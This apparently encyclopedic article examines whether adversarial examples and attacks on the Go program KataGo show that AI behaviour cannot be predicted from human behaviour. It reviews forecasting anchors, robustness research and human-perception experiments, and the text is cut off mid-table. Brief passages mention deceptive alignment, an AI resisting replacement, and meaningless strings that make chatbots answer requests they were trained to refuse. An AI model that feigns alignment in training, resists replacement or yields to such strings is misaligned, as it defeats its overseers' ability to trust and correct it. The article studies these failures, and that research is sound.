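# Adversarial examples and other non-human failures as evidence against predicting AI from human behaviour

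## Predicting AI behaviour by comparison with people

People often forecast what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do by asking what a person would do in its place. A programmer expects a coding assistant to make the same mistakes as a hurried colleague. A safety researcher wonders whether a system that learns it will be replaced will resist, as an employee might. Forecasts like these, based on how people behave or make mistakes, are human-anchored predictions. Critics of this approach point to alien failures, which are errors an AI system makes that people do not make in a comparable situation. An image-recognition program can name the wrong object after a change to a photograph that is too slight for anyone to notice. Some language models have been unable to repeat certain words. Adding meaningless strings of characters to a request can make a chatbot give answers that its developers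 trained it to refuse.

Researchers disagree over how much such failures prove, and the disagreement turns partly on how these systems come to behave as they do.

### How the systems learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus describes these as large collections of simple computing units, loosely compared to neurons in the brain. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in the network. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A large network has billions of these weights, which determine what it does and are not chosen by hand.

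Training sets a neural network's weights. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* lists a dataset, a performance metric and an optimization algorithm among the ingredients of training. For image labelling, the dataset might be ImageNet, a collection of pictures with labels that people supplied ("bicycle", "Beagle"), and the metric might be 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then searches for weights that score well. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, so engineers give it a loss L, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct label. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed a little. It then replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this over the whole dataset many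 times.

No one tells the network what a beagle looks like or checks that it relies on the features a person would use. The engineers know the training procedure and the network's score, but they have to find out afterwards, if they can, how it arrives at its answers.

A language model is a neural network that learns in this way from text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model receives as single symbols. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token at each position. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a quarrel equally well, but it is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one through further training, for instance on sample conversations and on people's ratings of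 its answers.

People wrote most of the text used to pre-train language models and gave many of the ratings used to train them. This is a reason to compare language models with people that doesn't apply to a program that only labels photographs, though how strong this reason is remains unsettled. Language models learn to simulate characters, called personas, and a commentator quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) finds it "very much up for debate" what kind of object a persona is.

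### Steinhardt's anchors

In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning (ML) researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a series of blog posts that weighed the comparison with people against other ways of predicting AI behaviour. He began with emergence, which *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) defines as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale, as when a larger network can do something that smaller versions could not. He had already given an example in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*: the language model GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic appeared over only a thirtyfold increase in size. Anyone who forecasts by extending present trends will miss such changes.

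The alternative is to reason from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose record gives a starting estimate. Steinhardt did this in an *Appendix* to the series. He had four historical examples of emergence in machine learning, but admitted they were a sketchy basis for extrapolation, since they might be the start of a trend or cherry-picked. So he looked at other sciences and found that emergence is very common, especially in biology, which he considers the field most like machine learning. He concluded that we should expect emergence by default in machine learning too.

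Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, called such reference classes "anchors". He considered the most obvious anchor, current ML systems, a good starting point, but one that fails to account for abilities that have not emerged yet. The human anchor fills part of that gap. A forecaster using the optimization anchor considers what an ideal optimizer would do in a future system's position; the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories comes from this kind of reasoning. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), Steinhardt applied this anchor at length to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other aim. However, the optimization anchor ignores most of what researchers know about actual neural networks.

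He was most enthusiastic about complex systems, which include brains, organizations, economies and ecosystems, and he thought they had received little attention given their relevance. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) have since used the concepts of complexity science to examine language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. In complexity science, emergence means that a system of many parts acquires higher-level properties that can be described more simply, with fewer variables.

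### Abilities, errors and motives

Steinhardt used the human anchor narrowly. He proposed looking for things that people do well and current ML systems do badly, and expecting that systems far enough in the future will do them too. He acknowledged that this method doesn't show when that will happen. It also doesn't imply that a machine will acquire an ability the way people do, or make human mistakes when using it.

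This kind of comparison is older than his posts. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) drew on cognitive science to argue that the neural networks of the time differed from human intelligence in crucial ways, even though they equalled or beat people at some tasks. One of their examples, highlighted in the Alignment Newsletter, is the Atari game Frostbite, which a person can learn to play in a couple of hours, far faster than the learning algorithms of the day. A forecaster who uses the human anchor expects later AI systems to close such gaps.

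In its general sense, the human anchor is the use of humans as the reference class for predicting what AI systems will do. People use it to predict much more than abilities, including errors. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives the example of a language model that has seen programmers make a particular bug many times. The model will reproduce the bug when someone asks it for the function, even if in some sense it could write the function correctly. Human mistakes are a guide to the model's mistakes here because the model learned from them.

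People also use the comparison to predict AI's motives. The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025) suggests telling the public that AI will probably become more like people in having goals and solving problems independently, but without their prosocial instincts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI to have strange drives that have little in common with human ones. Joe Carlsmith responds in his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this concern has real force, but he finds it less worrying than they do, particularly for systems of intermediate capability.

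A forecaster could do well with one of these uses and badly with another. Even if we knew that a machine would one day plan as well as a person, we would know little about whether it would misread a blurred road sign as a person would, and we could not infer its goals from either.

### How much weight Steinhardt gave to humans

In a later post of the series, Steinhardt gave his anchors numerical weights. He wrote that successful forecasters usually average over many reference classes rather than rely on one, so he recommended using all of them and giving more weight to those that match the question better. His list includes the ideal-optimizer reasoning under "thought experiments". The last column below converts his weights, which add up to 10.7, into shares.

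| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current ML | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

Steinhardt gives humans a weight of 0.3 out of 10.7, or about 2.8%, which is less than a thirteenth of the weight he gives current ML. The practical difference is larger than these weights suggest, because he seriously considered any hypothesis that came from one of his top three anchors. If he could not strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he put at least a 30% chance on the other two eventually supporting it. He did not do the same for hypotheses that came from the human anchor.

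His main reason was that humans are a single example, while current ML, complex systems and thought experiments are each broad classes. Billions of people share one evolutionary history and one kind of brain, so they amount to roughly one observation in a sample of possible intelligent systems. He also wrote that anthropomorphic reasoning is intuitively very persuasive and has a mixed track record at best. In the comments he added that intuitions about human behaviour already shape how we think about intelligent agents, so we probably give them too much weight by default and have to make a conscious effort to consider anything else.

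The 3% leaves out some of the evidence about people in Steinhardt's forecasts, because brains, organizations and economies are counted under complex systems. He also said that the right weights depend on the question. One reader thought a general ranking might be counterproductive, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt replied that it is better to work on concrete disagreements, but that people hold strong implicit views about the anchors and a list of numbers quickly reveals those views.

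### The exchange over adversarial examples

In a comment on the post that introduced the anchors, one reader said Steinhardt was far too cautious about using humans as an anchor, and called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a traditional blind spot. The reader said that people who expected human-like AI had correctly predicted that brain-inspired networks would succeed, that they would need long training, as people need long education, and that they would share many human cognitive limits.

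Jon Garcia, another commenter, accepted part of this. Garcia wrote that brains and neural networks have some similarities, and that once engineers build agents with goals, humans will for a long time be the best model we have for understanding them. But Garcia also brought up adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually by automated search, so that a model gets them wrong while people still judge them correctly. Because these alterations can be imperceptible to people, Garcia concluded that something in these networks works in a qualitatively different way from the human brain, "something alien" that makes them fragile in a way that is hard to describe in human terms.

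The commenter gwern called this highly debatable. Researchers had worked on adversarial examples for human brains and had shown considerable control over neural activity, although they could observe very little of the brain. Someone attacking a network can know every weight and compute how any small change to the input affects the output. Nobody has that access to a person's visual system, so networks and people have never been tested under the same conditions. Gwern also cited theoretical work that attributes adversarial examples to the most obvious difference between networks and brains, the networks' much smaller size. Roughly, a network needs far more weights to fit its training data without sudden jumps between similar inputs than it needs just to fit the data.

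The reply was that human illusions are different because they exploit assumptions about continuity, lighting and depth. A microscopic change in texture, on this view, does not usually turn a person's good guess into a confident, wild error. In response, gwern cited an experiment in which people did better than chance at matching noise-like adversarial images to the labels machines gave them. Another commenter thought that some gap in robustness probably exists, mostly because networks fit noise in their training data, whereas the early stages of biological vision filter noise out by compressing the signal heavily. This commenter expected the gap to narrow as networks became more like brains in size and training.

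Garcia also made a point about goals, which started a much longer argument. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and Garcia saw no reason why the first generally intelligent machines should have values less alien than those of "a superintelligent spider". One side held that revenge, guilt and the sense of fairness rest on reactions encoded in the human genome. It argued that a machine can design solar cells without these reactions, and that its developers could instead give it a drive no human has ever had, such as raising the balance of a particular bank account. The other side held that people learn most of their values from their culture, and that a system which learns from human data will end up somewhere within the wide range of human values. The sceptic's rule of thumb was to distrust any human comparison that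 fits only neurotypical people and fails for psychopaths or people with autism.

### The argument in three premises

Garcia's remark about images compresses an argument that many people have found persuasive. Written out, it runs:

1. AI models fail on inputs where people do not.
2. Such failures show that the models work by a different mechanism from the one people use.
3. A different mechanism makes human-anchored predictions unreliable.

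If all three hold, forecasters should not rely on the human comparison.

The first premise rests on observation, but it also depends on a fair comparison between machines and people. Gwern's point about access matters here, because if an attacker with complete knowledge of a person's brain could fool that person just as badly, then the record of machine failures reflects what attackers can currently do to machines, and the premise is weaker than it looks.

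The second premise is that different errors indicate different inner workings. It goes back at least to the first year after researchers described adversarial images. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), on the website of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, reasons that the features people use to perceive the world are very different from those the networks use, because people cannot tell the altered images from the originals and the networks can. The notes label this a speculative thought. Someone who blames the errors on the networks' size would dispute it, since a small system and a large one can make different errors while working on the same principle.

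The third premise, about prediction in general, rests on the idea that predicting one system from another is safe when the same causes operate in both, and otherwise relies on surface likeness. Some people reach a similar conclusion without appealing to strange failures. In a post that Sean Goedecke summarises, Halvar Flake describes a language model as nothing more than a function from sequences of language to other sequences, and human brains as far more complex and far harder to predict. Flake concludes that words such as "goals" and "personality" are misleading when people apply them to such models. Goedecke agrees with the descriptions of the model and the brain.

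As stated, the third premise applies to predictions about any subject. A misread photograph would count as much against a forecast about a chatbot's motives as against a forecast about how the next photograph will be read. Garcia did not apply the premise that broadly, and relied on the orthogonality thesis for goals instead.

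## Attacks on image classifiers and Go programs

The altered photographs that Garcia had in mind go back to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They took pictures that a trained network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every network they studied, and people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture, including one of a school bus, as an ostrich. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different photographs, so the errors were not specific to one network's weights.

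### What counts as an adversarial example

An image reaches a network as a list of D numbers between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose the network gives class c the probability p(c | x) for an image x whose correct class is c*. A change δ to that image makes an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

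- The class with the highest probability p(c | x + δ) is no longer c*.
- The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is at most ε.

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation δ by its largest change to any single value, and for CIFAR-10 they usually set the limit, ε, at 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Some tests instead limit the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

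This definition assumes that a change smaller than ε does not change the right answer. The definition does not mention people, but only experiments on human observers can check that assumption.

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which no such δ exists. Nobody can try every δ, so testers run a set of strong attacks, usually the four in AutoAttack, and count an image as robust if all of them fail. Published figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

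### Robust accuracy in 2026

Ordinary networks typically score about 0% on this test. The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout training and train it on the altered images with their original labels. This lowers the loss on the worst image within ε of each training image, rather than on the training image itself.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared undefended models with the 186 defended models on RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard. The table lists the most robust model on each of the leaderboard's four tests. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and the ImageNet test uses larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

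| Test | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, an attacker can still make the best defended network misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right. On CIFAR-100, the share is two fifths. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared defended and undefended networks of the same design and found an average loss of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

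So the first premise of the argument against human comparison is well supported for image classifiers, at least if people ignore such changes. The second premise, that the failures reveal a different mechanism, depends on why they happen, and researchers have proposed several incompatible explanations.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest account. Take a single unit that multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative one by the same amount. Every change now pushes the sum the same way, and the total shift is

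3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel out. The typical shift would be √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the deliberate one. If the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the deliberate change multiplies those odds by 2.6, while the random one typically alters them by less than 2%. This explains how a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail when an attacker computes a change of the same size.

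Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that common deep networks, though not single sums, behave almost linearly over short distances. That suggested an attack that needs very little computation. The attacker calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, as training does for each weight, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known example, a network labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

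Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks work better when they take many small steps, recalculating the slope each time, than when they take this single step. If networks were as linear as the theory requires, the extra steps would help little.

A recent theorem supports a version of the linear account for networks that have learned nothing at all. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition that applies the same small set of weights at every position. They gave the weights random values and let the sign of the output stand for one of two classes. Their argument has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

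1. The output at the starting image is no larger than some constant a.
2. The slope there is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance 2a/C of the image, the slope changes by no more than C/3, so it stays above 2C/3.

Moving a distance 2a/C against the output therefore changes it by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single step of gradient descent is enough. For most images the distance is of the order of ‖x‖/√D, the size of one typical value in the image. The whole change, though spread over the image, therefore has about the same Euclidean length as blacking out one value, up to a constant that depends on the network.

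The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth units and layers that do not widen too much, and it covers random weights, not trained ones. Still, a network with random weights has no concept of a cat that could differ from ours. If such a network is this fragile, fragility alone is weak evidence of what a trained network has learned, so the second premise needs more support than the existence of adversarial examples.

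### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for that evidence in the training data. They defined a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image within ε to make f as misleading as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. An example might be a faint texture that occurs slightly more often in photographs of cats than of dogs.

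Their key experiment trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. They took each training picture, say of a dog, picked another class at random, say "cat", and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat". They then stored the altered picture with the label "cat" and trained a new network from scratch on the resulting set. The new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, where guessing would get 10% and normal training got 95.3%.

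The new network could only have learned this from the slight alterations, because the visible content of the pictures had no relation to the labels. A stricter second version of the experiment gave each class the label of the next class, so a network that learned from the visible content would get every test picture wrong. The network trained on these labels still classified 43.7% of the real test set correctly.

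On this account, the altered dog picture contains patterns that do go with the label "cat" in real photographs. The network responds to them because its training rewarded it for doing so, which means an adversarial example is hardly an error. The account also explains why one altered picture fools many networks, since they all learned from data that contain the same patterns.

Preetum Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* by building adversarial examples that neither fool other networks nor teach a new network anything useful. So attacks can exploit real patterns, as the earlier experiment shows, but they can also succeed without them. Salvatore and colleagues object instead that accepting non-robust features as legitimate means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision.

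This account supports the second premise better than the others do, because it identifies a concrete difference in the cues that networks and people rely on. But that difference comes from what the training rewarded, so a system with other training data or another objective might not have it.

### The size of the network

Gwern had argued that networks are fragile because they are small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) give a theorem of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A network with a low constant is smooth, so a small δ cannot change its output much. Suppose a network with p weights fits n training examples, each made of d numbers, more closely than label noise should allow. They prove that, under broad assumptions about the data, its Lipschitz constant must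 be at least of the order of √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. A network can fit the labels with roughly 50,000 weights, one for each image. At that size, ignoring constants, the bound is √3,072 ≈ 55. Lowering it to 1 requires 50,000 × 3,072 weights, or about 154 million. Fitting the data smoothly can therefore take thousands of times as many weights as merely fitting it.

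The theorem gives only the minimum size a network needs to be smooth. A large network can be smooth, but nothing in ordinary training makes it so, so increasing size alone may not eliminate adversarial examples.

### Which images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues asked what the whole set of images that a network confidently classifies as a cat looks like, rather than starting with a photograph and looking for a nearby image that the network misclassifies. They called this set the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" and defined it as all images x with p(cat | x) > 0.9.

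To draw samples from it, they repeated the following procedure many times:

1. Fill an image with random noise, choosing each value evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate how each value should change to raise the logarithm of p(cat | x), and take a step in that direction.
3. Reset any value that has gone below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until p(cat | x) passes 0.9.

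They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy, in two ways. One was the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions.

Their other estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first along a line, but only about 3.5% further in 20 dimensions, because distances become more similar as dimensions are added. The dimension can therefore be estimated from the observed ratios, although the method underestimates high values when samples are limited.

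The first network Salvatore and colleagues tested labelled 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%. Its manifolds had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The manifolds of an ordinary ImageNet network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The sampled images look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension.

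They also examined CLIP, a model that learned from a very large number of captioned images and scores how similar any image is to any text. They defined the manifold as all images that score at least 0.6 against a text. That is a strict threshold, since real photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague description and white noise scores about 0.25. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar texts, the participation ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

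As a control, they used a string of meaningless letters, which no photograph could match, and measured a dimension statistically indistinguishable from that of the real descriptions. This rules out the explanation that the manifold for "bedroom" is large because bedrooms vary so much. The measurement also reveals very little about CLIP's concept of a bedroom, since meaningless text gives the same result.

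### From dimension to fragility

If the images that a network calls cats fill nearly all of image space, then every picture of a dog must lie close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise in a simplified model, where the manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

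where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius (the root mean square of its semi-axes). The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The image and the centre of the ellipsoid are both random points, and in each such direction their squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is zero unless the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions that the ellipsoid does fill.

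With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for an ellipsoid of 20 dimensions and 2 for one of 3,060. In simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. The average squared distance between two random images is 512. The model captures the trend but does not by itself account for adversarial examples, because an attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3.

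The theory predicts that more robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension and that random images should lie further from those manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and confirmed them. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 in the ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones, although they had not been trained to reduce it. The squared distance from random images to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the manifolds for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples looked recognisably like those animals.

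The correlation is clear, but its cause is less certain. By definition, small changes to the input cannot change a robust network's output much, so a search that starts from noise has to move further from it to reach 90% confidence. The resulting samples keep less of the noise's evenly spread variation, which lowers their measured dimension. Robustness and dimension may therefore partly measure the same thing. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60 to 70% confident even on pictures they label correctly, while ordinary networks are often above 95%.

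### Whether photographs can stand in for human perception

The human side of this comparison comes from the photographs in standard datasets, but people can recognise far more than these. They can identify a cat in a grainy picture, a pencil drawing, a photographic negative or a silhouette, none of which are among the CIFAR-10 cats.

Strictly speaking, the set of images that a person would accept as a cat also has full dimension. If someone still accepts a photograph after any one of its values changes very slightly, the set extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The comparison only makes sense if it is about how much the images vary in each direction.

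If photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10, adding independent noise with the same total variance as the photographs raises the ratio to about 40. The numerator (Σλ)² becomes four times as large, while the denominator Σλ² hardly changes because the noise is spread thinly over 3,072 directions. So even if people recognised every cat under that much noise, their ratio would remain far below the ordinary network's 3,060 and much closer to the 250 of the most robust networks. Drawings, negatives and silhouettes would raise it further, but nobody has measured by how much.

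This objection applies more strongly to the neighbour method. Two noisy cat photographs differ in every direction, so even moderate noise can raise that method's estimate steeply. The contrast between 20 and 500 could therefore be largely a result of using clean photographs.

A search with full access to the network found the machine's images, whereas photographers supplied the human ones, so gwern's point about unequal access applies here too.

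The ordinary network assigns more than 90% probability to "cat" for images that look like noise to people. That is an alien failure under any reasonable estimate of what people accept. The stand-in for the human figure matters only for the claim that such images exponentially outnumber the ones people would accept, and that claim is much less secure for the most robust networks than for ordinary ones.

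### Beating a superhuman Go program

All of these accounts concern thousands of continuous values that an attacker can change slightly. In Go, however, each of the 361 points on a full-sized board is empty, black or white, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go players are also opponents, so training a program against itself ought to expose its weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates its chance of winning. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

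The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained a second program, starting from random weights, against frozen copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weaker versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

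The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The attack depended on a scoring convention of computer Go, under which KataGo got no credit for territory that still had stray enemy stones in it. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

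Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which exposed a real misjudgement. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo only a little. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on good home hardware.

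KataGo beats the best professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Someone who predicted KataGo's play from that of human champions would not have expected this, because no champion loses nearly every game to a player whom amateurs can beat.

People can understand this trick, unlike a pattern of altered pixels. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other leading programs.

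### How later defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues examined later versions of this defence and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board directly, in case the older design's focus on local patterns caused the weakness. Each time, they trained new attackers against the finished program. The table shows the results. One of them, at 65,536 visits, comes from *Beyond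 the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
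| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers won with some form of ring. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. The program would give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating an earlier board then kept it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

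The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program with nine rounds of training won only 4% at 4,096. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested this on 24 games that Wang's team had supplied. The earlier defences had also worked well against existing attacks but failed when someone trained a new attacker against them.

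Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional design as the cause, since the transformer lost too, and suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions, and rings rarely come up in its games. When it is trained on rings, it learns to handle those particular ones. The attackers' later rings differ in size and in the stones they enclose, but people find these differences subtle and the rings no harder to handle. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. A forecaster who expected KataGo to learn from its defeats as a novice does would have been wrong about every version up to May 2024.

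## What people see in images built to fool machines

An adversarial example counts as a non-human failure only if people judge the altered picture correctly. Researchers at first assumed that people would, because the alterations looked like faint noise to them. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption by showing people such pictures in controlled experiments.

### Brief glimpses

One altered picture often fools many networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether such a picture might also fool a person. They computed each alteration on ten networks at once, because a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail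 that people cannot see. They let each pixel value change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People notice a change of that size, but with enough time they generally still name the object correctly.

The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to label the picture. The pairs of labels were cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage.

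People might do worse on altered pictures simply because the alterations reduce image quality. To control for this, the experimenters turned some alterations upside down before adding them, which preserves their size and texture but stops them lining up with the object. They tested both kinds on two networks that had not been used to make the images. The aligned alterations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels.

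People also made more mistakes with the aligned alterations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished this experiment as the first of their own series in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Most people took part with more than one pair of classes, and accuracy was lower with the aligned alterations in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and pair.

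In a further condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs. Damage to the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the alterations must contain something that people also associate with the target.

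This experiment counts an answer as correct if it matches the one people give when they have time. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed that hurried people make some of the machines' mistakes, and they acknowledged that unhurried people generally do not. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the aligned alterations and 8.9% with the control. They concede that some of the original effect may have occurred because such large alterations cover parts of the animal.

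### Guessing the machine's label

Gwern had answered Garcia with an experiment in which people matched noise-like images to the labels machines gave them. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments of this kind in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Most used "fooling images", patterns that a search program has evolved until a network confidently gives them a label such as "bagel" or "baseball". In most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone asked people to "think like a machine" and pick the label the network had chosen, so the task directly tests human-anchored prediction.

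They reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table gives both figures for six of the experiments, each of which recruited about 200 people.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
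|---|---|---|---|
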